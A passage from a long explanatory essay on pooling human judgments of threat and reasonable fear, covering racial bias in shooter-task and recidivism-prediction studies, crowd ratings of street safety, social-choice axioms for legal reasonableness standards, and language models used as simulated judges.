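The bias has turned up in many later experiments, but it is small. *Is the Evidence from Racial Bias Shooting Task Studies a Smoking Gun?* (Mekawi and Bresin, 2015) combined 42 studies. People were quicker to shoot armed Black men than armed white men, by 0.13 standard deviations, and slower to hold fire against unarmed Black men than unarmed white men, by 0.11. Their threshold for shooting was 0.19 standard deviations lower for Black men, with a confidence interval from just above zero to 0.37. According to Pacific Standard's *Many Are Quicker to Shoot If the Target Is Black*, players in states with more permissive gun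 laws shot more unarmed Black men, so the bias may differ between places.

Majority voting can still turn a difference this small into a large gap when raters are evenly split. Suppose half of them would flag a white man, and their thresholds follow a bell curve. If they lower their thresholds by 0.19 standard deviations for a Black man who behaves identically, about 58 percent will flag him. A majority of 101 independent raters would then flag the white man half the time and the Black man about 94 percent of the time.

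### Police officers in simulators

Students pressing buttons in an experiment differ from police officers in real encounters, which last longer than 630 milliseconds. Cesario (2021), in *What can experimental studies of bias tell us about real-world group disparities?*, argues that experiments like these can't explain real-world disparities because they leave out much of the information people have when they make such decisions. For example, an officer usually knows why someone called the police and can see how a suspect is behaving.

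Training alone doesn't seem to remove the bias from the button-pressing version. In *The World Is Not Black and White*, Sadler, Correll and colleagues found anti-Black bias in the response times of both students and police officers. James, James and Vila (2016) found the opposite in a more realistic test, which put 80 patrol officers through deadly-force simulations. The officers showed clear implicit bias against Black suspects, yet they were slower to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white ones, and less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects. The stereotype they held did not produce the behavior it seems to predict, perhaps because they were thinking about the public reaction to a shooting or about the researchers watching them.

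In 2025, Pleskac, Cesario and two colleagues published a larger simulator study of 659 Milwaukee officers. Replication Index's *Pleskac, Cesario, Johnson, & Gagnon (2025) find Evidence of Racial Bias* (2025) argues that the study's data show racial bias in officers' use of lethal force. This is one critic's reading, written with help from ChatGPT, but it shows that better equipment has not ended the dispute.

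Different tests of the same stereotype also produce different results for the same people. Laukenmann and Calanchini (2025), in *Towards a Process-level Understanding of Correspondence among Indirect Measures of Racial Threat*, note that earlier research often found relatively poor agreement among the shooter task, a weapon identification task in which people first see a face, and the implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair words or pictures. Developers who screened raters with different tests might therefore reject different people. They also can't subtract a laboratory estimate of shared bias from their labels, because the bias depends on the task and could even change direction.

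### Size, strength and faces

People can misjudge a stranger even when they have plenty of time. *Racial Bias in Judgments of Physical Size and Formidability* (Wilson, Hugenberg and Rule, 2017) reports seven studies in which people judged young men from photographs and other information. Participants thought young Black men were taller, heavier, more muscular and more capable of causing harm than young white men. The difference in judgments remained after the researchers accounted for the men's actual upper-body strength. Participants who judged a Black man to be more formidable were also more willing to justify force against him in a hypothetical arrest.

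Black participants also judged the Black men to be more muscular, but did not judge them to be more harmful. So the same two groups of raters can share a bias on one question and differ on another. A developer who found that Black and white raters agreed on "How strong is this man?" could wrongly conclude that they would also agree on "How dangerous is he?"

People also form impressions of character from faces, and researchers can estimate how much of the variation in these impressions is shared. *The Unique Contributions of Perceiver and Target Characteristics in Person Perception* (Hehman, Sutherland and colleagues, 2017) analyzed about 700,000 ratings of faces. It divided the variation into differences between faces that raters agree about, differences between harsh and generous raters, and personal reactions, in which one rater dislikes a face that another likes. Personal reactions accounted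 for a substantial part of the variation, and the size of each part depended on which trait people were judging.

Averaging removes most of what is personal to each rater, so the average scores from two panels can agree closely even when individual raters agree only weakly. If the scores that any two raters give a set of faces have a correlation of only 0.2, the average scores from two separate panels of 50 raters would have a correlation of about 0.93. The averages measure only what raters have in common, which could be knowledge or a stereotype, so a developer can't conclude from the high correlation that she has measured something about the men in the photographs.

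Raters' shared impressions of who looks trustworthy seem to have little to do with who is. In *Can People Detect the Trustworthiness of Strangers Based on Their Facial Appearance?*, Bastian Jaeger and colleagues (2022) paid students to decide whether to trust people whose photographs they saw, or to predict how trustworthy those people had been. The students' choices and predictions were unrelated to how the people had behaved. Trustworthiness here meant returning money in an experiment, which is very different from not attacking someone, so the study doesn't prove that faces reveal nothing about danger. But anyone who labels faces as threatening should have to show that the ratings predict behavior, however closely the raters agree.

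### The bias of crowds

Measures of implicit bias are also more stable for groups than for individuals. A person who takes the implicit association test twice often gets noticeably different scores, and one person's score poorly predicts their behavior. But average scores for whole regions change little from year to year, and regions with higher averages tend to have larger racial disparities.

In *The Bias of Crowds*, Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2017) explain this by treating implicit bias mainly as a feature of places and situations. They propose that people's surroundings bring certain associations to mind, such as a link between Black men and crime. Which associations come to mind for one person at a given moment depends on many passing influences, but a region's average stays much the same because its segregation and local news change little. They liken implicit bias to the wave in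 a sports stadium, which nobody could understand by studying one spectator.

Paul Connor and Ellen Evers reply in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)* (2020) that ordinary measurement error explains the pattern just as well. People may have fairly stable biases that the test measures badly, in which case averaging thousands of scores would remove the error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores vary for three reasons: differences between regions, with a standard deviation of 1 point; lasting differences between people in the same region, with one of 4; and random error on the day, with one of 5. The correlation between one person's scores on two days will then be

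(1² + 4²) / (1² + 4² + 5²) ≈ 0.40.

If researchers instead test 1,000 new people in each region each year, the correlation between regional averages in two years will be

1² / (1² + (4² + 5²)/1,000) ≈ 0.96.

In this example, everyone has a fixed personal bias, yet the averages are far steadier than individual scores. Steady averages therefore can't show whether bias comes from individuals or from their surroundings.

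Pooling threat judgments carries much the same risk under either explanation. If most of the raters live in places with similar news and similar segregation, their average will be steady from one batch to the next, but that consistency won't be evidence that the average is right.

### What viewers saw in a car chase

A bias can also be common within one group and rare in another. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the US Supreme Court considered a police chase in Georgia that ended when a deputy rammed the fleeing driver's car and left him paralyzed. Eight of the nine justices thought a video of the chase was so clear that no reasonable juror could deny the driver had endangered the public. The Court posted the video online.

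Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (*Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, 2009) showed about 1,350 Americans the police chase video from *Scott v. Harris*. A substantial majority agreed with the Supreme Court about the danger and the need for force. But Black viewers, people with low incomes, liberals and residents of the Northeast were more likely to side with the driver. Viewers with egalitarian values tended to see less danger than viewers who valued hierarchy and individualism.

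A majority of this sample would have agreed with the Court, but a vote in some communities could have gone the other way. The study can't show which viewers judged the danger correctly, because nobody can rerun the chase to see whether the driver would have hit someone. Kahan and colleagues criticize the Court more narrowly, for treating a view common among identifiable groups of citizens as one that no reasonable person could hold.

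### Predicting who will reoffend

Later events provide a better check on predictions about criminal defendants. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested whether ordinary people could match COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They drew 1,000 defendants from records in Broward County, Florida, and wrote a short description of each, with age, sex, current charge and criminal history. Twenty online workers judged each defendant. Each worker judged 50 defendants and learned after every prediction whether it was correct.

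A typical worker was right about 62.8 percent of the time, and a majority vote of the 20 workers was right 67.0 percent of the time. COMPAS was right in 65.2 percent of cases, a difference that was not statistically significant. According to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), Dressel and Farid matched this accuracy with a formula that used only age and number of previous convictions.

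Pooling raised the workers' accuracy by only about 4 percentage points. If they had erred independently, a majority vote of twenty workers who were each right 62.8 percent of the time would have been right about 87 percent of the time, a gain of 24 points. Their errors overlapped because they had all read the same few facts, which misled them about the same defendants.

Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, examined the same predictions and found that, on average, 80 percent of the workers who judged a defendant agreed with one another. They describe this as a high level of agreement, but the verdicts the workers agreed on were wrong about a third of the time. Both the workers and COMPAS relied most heavily on a defendant's number of previous offenses, followed by age. For 18.9 percent of defendants, the workers'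 pooled verdict and COMPAS agreed and were both wrong, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error. Tan and colleagues found nothing in the records that clearly set these defendants apart.

The pooled errors also differed by race. PBS's *Criminal Sentencing Algorithm No More Accurate Than Random People on the Internet* gives these rates:

| Error | Black defendants | White defendants |
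|---|---|---|
| People wrongly predicted a new crime | 37.1% | 27.2% |
| COMPAS wrongly predicted a new crime | 40.4% | 25.4% |
| People wrongly predicted no new crime | 29.2% | 40.3% |
| COMPAS wrongly predicted no new crime | 30.9% | 47.9% |

The first two rows are percentages of the defendants who did not reoffend, and the last two are percentages of those who did. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the crowd wrongly predicted that Black defendants would reoffend about ten percentage points more often than it did for white defendants.

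The workers who produced these figures did not know any defendant's race. When Dressel and Farid gave the descriptions to new workers and included race, pooled accuracy was 66.5 percent, and Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* notes that the same racial pattern appeared. Tan and colleagues estimate that naming the race moved a defendant's score by only about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, up for Black defendants and down for white ones. So hiding race from raters would have removed very little of the gap, most of which came from other facts in the descriptions. Dressel points out in Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing* that Black Americans are more likely to have previous crimes on their records.

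A gap like this does not by itself prove that the crowd was biased. Suppose every defendant has either a 30 percent or a 60 percent chance of reoffending, and a judge who knows each person's risk flags everyone at 60 percent. If half of one group and a quarter of another are at 60 percent, she will wrongly flag 36 percent of the people in the first group who don't reoffend, but only 16 percent of those in the second. She treats people with the same risk alike, so the gap comes entirely from the groups' different mixes of risk. Someone in the first group who won't reoffend is still more likely to be wrongly flagged, and whether he has a complaint against her is a moral question that can't be answered from the error rates.

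### When the share of votes is not a probability

Dressel and Farid concluded that their results cast doubt on the whole effort to predict reoffending by algorithm. Bansak (2018) analyzed the same data in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* and disagreed. Courts often want to know how likely a defendant is to reoffend, not just whether the probability is above one half. Bansak therefore treated the share of workers who predicted a new crime as a probability and checked, for example, whether about 80 percent of defendants reoffended when 80 percent of workers predicted they would.

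The workers did badly on this test. Their votes were too often nearly unanimous, which made the crowd look much more certain than it should have been. Bansak measured the error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and what happened (1 for a new crime and 0 for none). Lower scores are better. The crowd of twenty people per defendant scored 0.240, significantly worse than two statistical models with access to similar facts. About 48 percent of the defendants reoffended, so the crowd did barely better than someone who gave every defendant a 48 percent chance without reading the descriptions, which would have scored about 0.250.

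The share of people who vote yes can overstate a risk even when every voter is sensible. If a defendant's record suggests a 60 percent chance of reoffending, twenty sensible people who must answer yes or no may all answer yes, which gives a vote share of 100 percent. Similarly, a threat label that records nine votes out of ten shows only how many people voted yes, so a moderator who reads it as a 90 percent chance of violence may be far off.

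Bansak acknowledges that Dressel and Farid never claimed the vote shares were probabilities. The statistical models were less clearly better on simple accuracy, and they also wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. The correction shows that the crowd was a poor source of probabilities, but not that an algorithm would be fair.

### People overestimate rare violence

Dressel and Farid's workers had an unusually easy task because nearly half the defendants reoffended and the workers learned the right answer after every guess. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and then changed these conditions, with 645 participants and four sets of records. They also asked for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Under conditions like the original ones, they reproduced the main result, with participants right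 64 percent of the time and COMPAS 65 percent.

The result changed when the question was whether a defendant would be arrested for a violent crime. Only 11 percent were, so someone who predicted that nobody would be arrested for one would have been right 89 percent of the time. COMPAS did no better than that, and participants did worse. They were right 83 percent of the time with feedback and 60 percent of the time without it.

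Participants mostly erred by overestimating the risk of violence. Without feedback they were wrong about 40 percent of the time, and since only 11 percent of defendants were arrested for violence, at least 29 of every 40 errors must have been false alarms. They made these errors even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare such arrests were. Lin and colleagues report individual accuracy here, not the accuracy of majority votes, but pooling does little to correct errors that lean so consistently in one direction.

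This result bears more directly on threat labels than the original experiment, because most people in a security video or a comment section are harmless, and raters rarely learn what happened next. Raters may also be poor at ranking people by risk. In another of the four sets, participants received detailed descriptions of people on probation. The half they considered riskiest included 58 percent of those who later returned to prison, compared with the 50 percent expected from picking half at random. The figure was 74 percent for an existing risk checklist and 80 percent for the researchers' own statistical model.

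### Streets that look safe

Pooled judgments have done better with places. *The Collaborative Image of The City* (Salesses, Schechtner and Hidalgo, 2013) describes Place Pulse, a project in which website visitors saw two street photographs side by side and clicked on the one that looked safer, more upper-class or more unique. Nearly 8,000 people from 91 countries cast 208,738 votes on 4,136 images of New York, Boston, Linz and Salzburg. The researchers scored each image from 0 to 10, based on how often people chose it and how well the images paired with it did.

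The voters agreed well. The researchers estimate that safety scores from two separate crowds of the same size would share about 86 percent of their variation. Scores from men and women, from older and younger voters, and from Americans and foreigners matched about as closely as scores from random halves of the crowd. The voters did not represent people in general, since about three quarters were men and the median age was 28, but the agreement between these groups suggests that the results did not depend much on who voted.

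For New York, the researchers also compared the scores with homicides. Population, area, income and age explained 69.9 percent of the variation in homicides between zip codes from 2003 to 2011. Adding ratings of how safe and how upper-class the streets looked raised this to 79.4 percent, so the ratings added information about where homicides happen. Without income and age, the ratings, population and area explained only 52.9 percent, so the ratings are more useful alongside income and age data than in place of them.

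The details of the model weaken the case for using such ratings on a particular street. Salesses and colleagues divided each zip code's score into a part that followed the broad pattern across the city and a part specific to that zip code. In the full model, the broad pattern in perceived safety was significantly related to homicides, but the part specific to the zip code was not. How much the scores varied within a zip code also mattered. Voters seem to have been better at recognizing the dangerous parts of the city than at telling a dangerous zip code from a safe one next to it. The researchers also go too far in arguing that a missing variable such as race or policing can't explain their results. Their reason is that the model's remaining errors showed no geographical pattern, but an omitted variable can affect the estimates without leaving such a pattern, and the model did not include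 race.

*Assessing Differences in Safety Perceptions Using GeoAI and Survey* (Kang and colleagues, 2023) collected 23,710 comparisons of street images from Stockholm and checked them against a survey of how safe residents felt. Lively areas looked safer in the images than residents found them. The survey also pools opinions, so it can't show how much crime there was, but residents know what their streets are like at midnight, unlike someone looking at a single photograph.

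In *"Perception Bias"*, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used a model trained on people's ratings to score street images of Houston for apparent safety, then compared the scores with violent crime rates. Some neighborhoods looked safer than their crime rates suggested, and others looked more dangerous. Even if appearance and crime correlate across a city, judging by appearance can therefore be seriously wrong about particular neighborhoods. A shabby but peaceful neighborhood could lose visitors or face extra policing as a result.

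### What arrest and crime records leave out

In the shooter task, researchers know the correct answer because they chose whether to put a gun or a wallet in the man's hand. Real outcomes are harder to establish. Dressel and Farid's study defined recidivism as committing a new offense, but the records show arrests. In three of the four datasets that Lin and colleagues used, the outcome was also a new arrest, and in the fourth it was a return to prison. As Popular Science notes, nobody can count everyone who breaks the law, only those whom the authorities catch and choose to convict.

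Checking threat ratings against crime records can make a shared bias look accurate when police attention follows the same stereotype as the raters. Suppose that in each of two neighborhoods, 30 of every 100 people released from jail commit another crime, but police catch 20 of the 30 in the first neighborhood and 10 in the second. The recorded reoffending rates will be 20 and 10 percent. Raters who think people from the first neighborhood are twice as dangerous will seem exactly right, and raters who correctly judge the two groups equally dangerous will seem biased.

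Homicide figures are less vulnerable, because police record most killings wherever they happen. But they are still a narrow check, because killings are rare, many happen indoors between people who know each other, and a zip code's total shows little about the risk to a stranger walking through it. If a street looks unsafe because of unreported muggings, homicide figures would make an accurate impression look like an error.

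Acting on a prediction of threat can make it impossible to check whether the prediction was right. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because he seems dangerous, nobody learns whether he would have hurt anyone. Tan and colleagues mention this as the problem of "selective labels". The records cover only the people whom judges released, who may differ from the people they detained. The same problem arises when a website deletes a threatening message and bans its author, or when a guard turns a man away at the door. The guard may go on believing that he prevented an attack even if the man would have done nothing.

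A developer with video can sometimes check threat ratings against what happened next, which is a much better test than arrest records. For the man who reaches into his pocket, she can let the clip run for two more seconds and see the phone. Such comparisons would show whether raters overestimate the threat from Black men more than from white men. They work only if nobody intervenes first, so nobody can find out what the four teenagers on the subway would have done if Goetz had not drawn his gun.

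## Choosing an aggregation rule when no outcome can settle the matter

Two more seconds of video can show whether a man was reaching for a phone, but not whether it was reasonable to be afraid of him. Anyone who wants to decide whether the fear was reasonable has to pool people's judgments without a known correct answer to check them against, and so has to choose an aggregation rule on grounds other than its past accuracy.

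Social choice theory, a field shared by economics and philosophy, studies how to choose an aggregation rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Condorcet examined one method, majority voting, and the economist Kenneth Arrow later introduced a more general approach. Arrow wrote down conditions, known as axioms, that any acceptable method should meet, and found that no method meets them all for the problem he studied.

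### Rubinstein's result and the union rule

The economist Ariel Rubinstein asked whether a court could derive the reasonable man of negligence law from the views of actual people. As Miller reports in *The "Reasonable Man" and other legal standards*, Rubinstein proved that any rule that meets a certain set of appealing conditions must be dictatorial, meaning that it always adopts one particular person's view. Such a rule is useless for an objective test, which is meant to stop one person's opinion from deciding what is reasonable.

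Miller started from a different understanding of the reasonable man and arrived at the "union rule", under which conduct is reasonable if at least one person in the group considers it reasonable. Any more inclusive rule would approve conduct that everyone considers unreasonable. A jury that followed the union rule could find a defendant negligent only if all the jurors agreed.

### Four axioms

In *Community Standards*, Miller (2013) developed a related model for American obscenity law, where the test is whether a work offends "contemporary community standards". Each person in the model classifies every possible work as obscene or not, and an aggregation rule combines these classifications into one for the community. The only restriction is that neither a person nor the community may classify every work as obscene.

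The model carries over easily to self-defense. Each person sorts possible situations of feared attack into those where the fear would be reasonable and those where it would not, and nobody may reject every fear. In these terms, the four axioms are:

- **Homogeneity.** If everyone sorts all the situations in the same way, that sorting is the community standard.
- **Responsiveness.** If people change their minds only by accepting more fears, the community standard can't start rejecting a fear that it used to accept.
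- **Anonymity.** If two people trade opinions, the community standard stays the same.
- **Neutrality.** If everyone swaps their judgments about two situations, the community standard swaps its judgments about them too.

Each of the four axioms seems harmless alone, but together they leave almost no alternative to the union rule. Miller proved that if each person accepts at least as many situations as there are people in the community, any rule that satisfies all four must count a fear as unreasonable only if everyone considers it unreasonable.

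Other rules can satisfy the axioms, but they differ from unanimity only when people accept very few situations. One of Miller's examples follows unanimity except when every person accepts exactly one situation, in which case it keeps only the most widely accepted situations. Miller's later version of the model, in *The Problem of Obscenity*, has infinitely many works, and these exceptions disappear.

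### Three people and five fears

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara judge five situations in which a woman fears that a stranger is about to attack her.

| The stranger | Ann | Ben | Cara | Majority vote | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs at her with a knife | Reasonable | Reasonable | Reasonable | Reasonable | Reasonable |
| Demands money, one hand in his pocket | Reasonable | Reasonable | Reasonable | Reasonable | Reasonable |
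| Follows her down three empty streets | Reasonable | Reasonable | Reasonable | Reasonable | Reasonable |
| Reaches into his jacket as he approaches | Reasonable | Unreasonable | Unreasonable | Unreasonable | Reasonable |
| Shouts at her from across the road | Unreasonable | Unreasonable | Unreasonable | Unreasonable | Unreasonable |

All three people accept at least three fears, so the theorem applies, and Ann's opinion about the jacket has to prevail over Ben's and Cara's. To see why, suppose a rule satisfies the axioms but adopts Ben and Cara's opinion instead. Now suppose all three become much stricter, so that Ann accepts only the fear of the man reaching into his jacket, Ben only the fear of the man who follows her, and Cara only the fear of the man demanding money.

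1. Nobody has become more accepting, so responsiveness keeps the jacket fear unreasonable.
2. All three people now reject the fear of the knife and the fear of the shout. If they all accepted exactly the other three fears, homogeneity would make these two unreasonable. They are even stricter than that, so by responsiveness the two remain unreasonable.
3. Each of the other three fears has exactly one supporter. Anonymity and neutrality give the rule no basis for telling them apart, so if the jacket fear is unreasonable, the other two are as well.
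4. Every fear is now unreasonable, which the model forbids. The rule therefore can't side with Ben and Cara.

Majority voting fails in the same imagined situation because no fear has more than one supporter out of three, so the majority rejects them all. As a repair, Miller considers the "semi-majority rule", which follows the majority unless it would reject everything, and then falls back on unanimity. When Ann, Ben and Cara are at their strictest, this rule switches to unanimity and accepts the jacket fear. If they then return to their more relaxed opinions in the table, majority voting resumes and rejects it. A defendant could lose her case because her neighbors had become more tolerant, which responsiveness is supposed to prevent.

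### The axioms and a shared stereotype

The jacket situation can be split into two that differ only in whether the stranger is a Black man or a white man. If everyone accepts the fear of the Black man, rejects the fear of the white man, and agrees about every other situation, homogeneity makes this difference part of the community standard by definition. Unanimity does the same even if people disagree about the other situations.

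None of the axioms requires situations that differ only in race to receive the same verdict. Neutrality, despite its name, requires only that any distinction between situations come from people's judgments rather than from the rule. A rule designed to treat two such situations alike would violate neutrality, because it singles them out for special handling.

A court also cannot add equal treatment as a fifth axiom. When everyone holds the same discriminatory standard, homogeneity requires the court to adopt it and the new axiom forbids this, so no rule can satisfy both. The court could instead restrict whose standards it counts. Miller already treats a person who would call everything obscene as unreasonable as a matter of law, and a court could treat anyone who judges the two strangers differently the same way. If every remaining person treats the pair alike, both unanimity and majority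 voting will too. But the court would have to justify excluding the others before it pooled the remaining standards.

The union rule, which counts a fear as reasonable if anyone accepts it, can make one person's prejudice the standard. If only Ann accepts the fear of the Black man, and nobody accepts the fear of the white man, the rule counts only the fear of the Black man as reasonable. A majority vote would have rejected both fears. Pooling usually removes idiosyncratic errors like Ann's.

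### Whom unanimity protects

Whom a unanimity rule favors depends on what everyone must agree on. If a fear counts as unreasonable only when everyone says so, the rule favors the frightened person over the person she hurt. But if a man in a clip is labeled a "threat" only when every rater chooses that label, the rule favors him over anyone he might attack. A developer might reason that a man is threatening whenever it would be reasonable to fear him, and so apply the union rule for reasonable fear to labels as well, which would let one nervous rater label him a threat.

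Suppose ten raters judge each clip independently, and each has a 20 percent chance of calling a harmless man a threat and an 80 percent chance of recognizing a dangerous one.

| Votes needed for the label "threat" | Harmless men flagged | Dangerous men missed |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten | 89% | 1 in 10 million |
| Six of ten | 0.6% | 3% |
| All ten | 1 in 10 million | 89% |

Real raters' errors overlap, so the actual figures would be less extreme, but the two forms of unanimity would still fail in opposite directions.

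Criminal juries also decide unanimously, but they don't follow the union rule. In New York, all twelve jurors must agree to acquit as well as to convict. If they can't agree, the judge can declare a mistrial, and prosecutors may bring the case again. If the three holdouts in the Goetz trial had not changed their minds, the jury would have neither convicted nor acquitted Goetz of assault. Under the union rule, a single juror who considered his use of force reasonable would have settled the question in his favor. Miller's model has no equivalent of a hung jury because each fear must be either reasonable or unreasonable, so disagreement always benefits the same side. A developer can create a third outcome by leaving disputed clips unlabeled, but a security system must eventually respond in some way to the person on camera.

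When the community is a whole city, unanimity comes close to the subjective test that New York's highest court rejected in *Goetz*. Miller observes that under unanimity, an obscenity defendant who belongs to the community should go free unless he considers his own work obscene. Likewise, a defendant who sincerely thinks her fear was reasonable would supply the one vote she needs. A court could limit the count to reasonable people, but Miller points out that it would have to identify them without looking at their judgments. Otherwise, it would create unanimity by excluding people who disagree.

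Unanimity is more workable in small groups. Miller and Perry (2013), in *A Group's a Group, No Matter How Small*, argue that a statement should count as defamatory only if everyone in the relevant community thinks so, and that this rule is plausible only if courts define that community as a small group. The three or four people who rate an online comment are a small group, but under a unanimity rule the label depends heavily on who they are. If 60 percent of the public would call a comment a threat, three randomly chosen raters will all do so only about 22 percent of the time.

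### When the law asks two questions

New York's rule on deadly force raises a further difficulty because it usually requires the defendant to reasonably believe both that he faces deadly force and that only deadly force will stop it. Majority votes on related questions like these can contradict one another, a problem that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described in 1986 and that is known as the doctrinal paradox.

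Miller proves that unanimity avoids the paradox in obscenity law. A work is obscene only if it both appeals to a "prurient interest" in sex and is patently offensive. If the community can condemn a work on each ground only when everyone agrees, it will condemn the work on both grounds exactly when every member does.

Self-defense reverses the logic, because the defendant needs a favorable answer to both questions. Suppose half the jurors think Goetz reasonably believed he was in deadly danger but unreasonably believed he had to shoot. The other half think his belief in the danger was unreasonable, but that nothing short of shooting would have stopped such an attack. Every juror therefore considers the shooting unjustified. Yet each belief seems reasonable to half the jurors, so if the court applies the union rule to each question separately, both beliefs pass and the shooting is justified.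 The court could avoid this by pooling only the jurors' overall verdicts. It could also require unanimity before calling either belief reasonable, but then one skeptical juror could defeat any claim of self-defense.

### Miller and Perry's case against the typical standard

In *The Reasonable Person*, Miller and Perry (2012) divide definitions of reasonableness in negligence law into positive and normative ones, which roughly correspond to typical and justified standards. They conclude that only normative definitions are logically acceptable, and that the problems with these are merely practical and can be partly overcome.

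They extended this approach to contract law in *Good Faith Performance*, where they call it "axiomatic jurisprudence" and argue that every definition of community standards is either theoretically unsound or impractical. Combined with Miller's theorem, the argument against a typical standard goes roughly like this:

1. A court that wants to apply a typical standard needs a rule for turning many people's views into one.
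2. The rule should satisfy homogeneity, responsiveness, anonymity and neutrality.
3. Only unanimity, or something very close to it, satisfies them all.
4. Courts can't use unanimity, because almost nothing would count as unreasonable.
5. Courts should therefore define reasonableness by what is justified.

"Logically" is too strong a word for this conclusion. Unanimity is consistent, which is why Miller describes the theorem as a possibility result. The fourth step rejects unanimity for a practical reason, that courts could hardly ever hold anyone liable, but Miller and Perry accept practical problems in a normative definition. The second step is a value judgment that a defender of the typical standard may not share.

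Miller describes three options for obscenity law: adopt unanimity, accept a rule that violates one of the axioms, or stop basing the standard on individuals' judgments, as Canada did when it turned to a test of harm. Anyone who wants to keep a typical standard of reasonable fear will probably choose the second option.

A court could also have normative reasons for using an average. Baker and Parameswaran (2023), in *Reasonableness*, model encounters between motorists and pedestrians who don't know how hard it is for the other to be careful. If the less careful of the two largely determines the risk of an accident, extra care by the other is wasted. Even a planner who knew how hard it was for each person to be careful would therefore hold most people to one common standard, set for someone of average ability, and make allowances only for the least able.

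This is a good argument for a common standard of driving, but it applies poorly to fear. A frightened person who waits one more second before shooting may save a life even if the stranger takes no care, so her extra care is not wasted. The model also averages people's abilities, not their opinions about who looks dangerous.

### Which axiom to give up

Homogeneity is the hardest axiom for a defender of the typical standard to abandon. If everyone agrees about every situation and the court still decides otherwise, the court is not applying a typical standard.

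Giving up anonymity would let some people's opinions count for more than others'. Miller's example is a rule that permits any work that either a majority or the President of the United States considers acceptable. A developer might have better reasons to give extra weight to the group a message targets, but those reasons concern who is harmed and who understands the message, not what most people think.

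Giving up responsiveness would be a smaller loss. The semi-majority rule violates it only when opinions move into or out of a state in which there is no fear that a majority considers reasonable. This is very unlikely in self-defense, since nearly everyone thinks it reasonable to fear a man running at them with a knife.

Neutrality is the best candidate to give up. Miller defends it by arguing that nobody has found an objective way to compare works for obscenity. But people can compare at least some threats by evidence. A man who runs at someone with a knife gives that person more reason to expect an attack than a man who shouts from across the road. In the proof about Ann, Ben and Cara, all three had to reject the fear of the knife while Ann still accepted the fear of a hand inside a jacket, and it's hard to imagine anyone holding both of Ann's views.

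If the model requires everyone to accept the fear of the knife, majority voting can never reject everything. It satisfies homogeneity, responsiveness and anonymity without modification, and it treats the other four situations alike. Miller considers a similar rule for obscenity, which permits a work if a majority accepts it or if it is the Bible, and objects that the rule favors one book over all others. The knife, however, deserves its special status because it is evidence about the danger.

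The table lists the five situations in one plausible order, from the strongest evidence of an attack to the weakest. Each person's standard is then a cutoff. Ann accepts the top four fears, Ben and Cara accept the top three, and majority voting selects the middle cutoff. Miller cites the legal scholar Bret Boyce's objection to this kind of averaging in obscenity law, which is that tolerance does not vary along a single dimension. The objection has some force here too, because following someone and reaching into a jacket are different kinds of clue, and sensible people could rank them either way. But majority voting works without a complete ranking as long as there is one fear that everyone accepts.

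Miller's theorem therefore does not rule out a typical standard of reasonable fear. But the standard avoids the theorem by comparing cases on their evidence, and that comparison depends on what counts as evidence. Armour's intelligent Bayesian would treat a Black stranger's hand in his jacket as stronger evidence of a threat than a white stranger's, and a court that accepted her ranking would build race into the standard before anyone voted.

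## When language models stand in for the crowd

Collecting people's judgments takes time and money, whichever aggregation rule a court or developer chooses. Some researchers now ask a language model instead of people. Models such as ChatGPT learn to produce text from a vast amount of human writing, so their answers already combine what many people have written. But nobody chose those people or the rule for combining them.

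### What kind of summary a model is

A language model is trained to predict the next word in an enormous number of passages, so it learns common patterns better than rare ones. If most people who write about meeting a stranger at night describe being afraid, the model will tend to continue such stories with fear. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, note that a model can be seen as an aggregation of its training data, which may give it the same biases as pooled labels. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, calls this tendency a "majoritarian bent" and thinks it makes models suitable for simulating an ordinary person's judgment.

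A language model learns from text, so people who post every day influence it more than people who never write anything down, whereas a poll counts each person once. People also write about the stranger who robbed them, but rarely about the thousands who walked past. Because the text stops at some date, a model reflects past majorities, a problem Arbel calls "democratic lag".

Developers then tune the model, partly by having people rate its answers, to make it more helpful and less likely to discriminate. If most people are more afraid of a Black stranger than a white one, the tuned model's answers may not reflect that. That could be welcome in a model that labels threats, but it would mislead a lawyer using the model to predict how a jury will react.

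### Three human studies repeated with models

Arbel used simulated participants to repeat three published studies of ordinary people's judgments, collecting nearly 10,000 decisions. Each decision came from a separate session with no memory of the others, so Arbel could randomly assign sessions to different versions of a story, as in an experiment with people. In the main setup, the language model played a particular person, such as a 61-year-old Hispanic woman who leans Democratic.

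One of the three was Jaeger's experiment on negligence, in which people cared more about whether others took a precaution than about whether it was worth its cost. The pooled answers of the seven models Arbel tested showed the same order of importance, as did the individual answers of six of them.

Another was a study of consent by the law professor Roseanna Sommers. In it, a customer buys something mainly to earn reward points, and the clerk lies either about what the product is or about whether it earns points. People said the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, yet they thought he had consented more in that version. Seven of eight models reproduced each of these two results.

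In the third study, a company promised a customer no fees, but the fine print allowed a charge of $2.99 per payment. People thought a court would probably enforce the fee, were less sure the customer had consented to it, and rated its fairness lowest. The ratings from all eight models followed the same order.

The models were much less accurate about the size of these effects:

| Change in the story | Change in people's average rating | Change in models' average rating |
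|---|---|---|
| 90% of others take the precaution, not 10% (negligence, 21-point scale) | +5.0 | +9.7 |
| The precaution is worth its cost (negligence, 21-point scale) | +1.1, not significant | +4.4 |
| The lie is about the points, not the product (consent, 7-point scale) | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| The lie is about the points, not the product (how much it mattered, 7-point scale) | +0.9 | +1.4 |

Arbel concludes that models are better at finding "what tends to matter" than at estimating how much it matters. This is a serious weakness for threat judgments. A model might correctly indicate that a stranger's race affects how much people fear him but get the size of the effect wrong, and the difference between one point and ten can decide which side of a cutoff he falls on.

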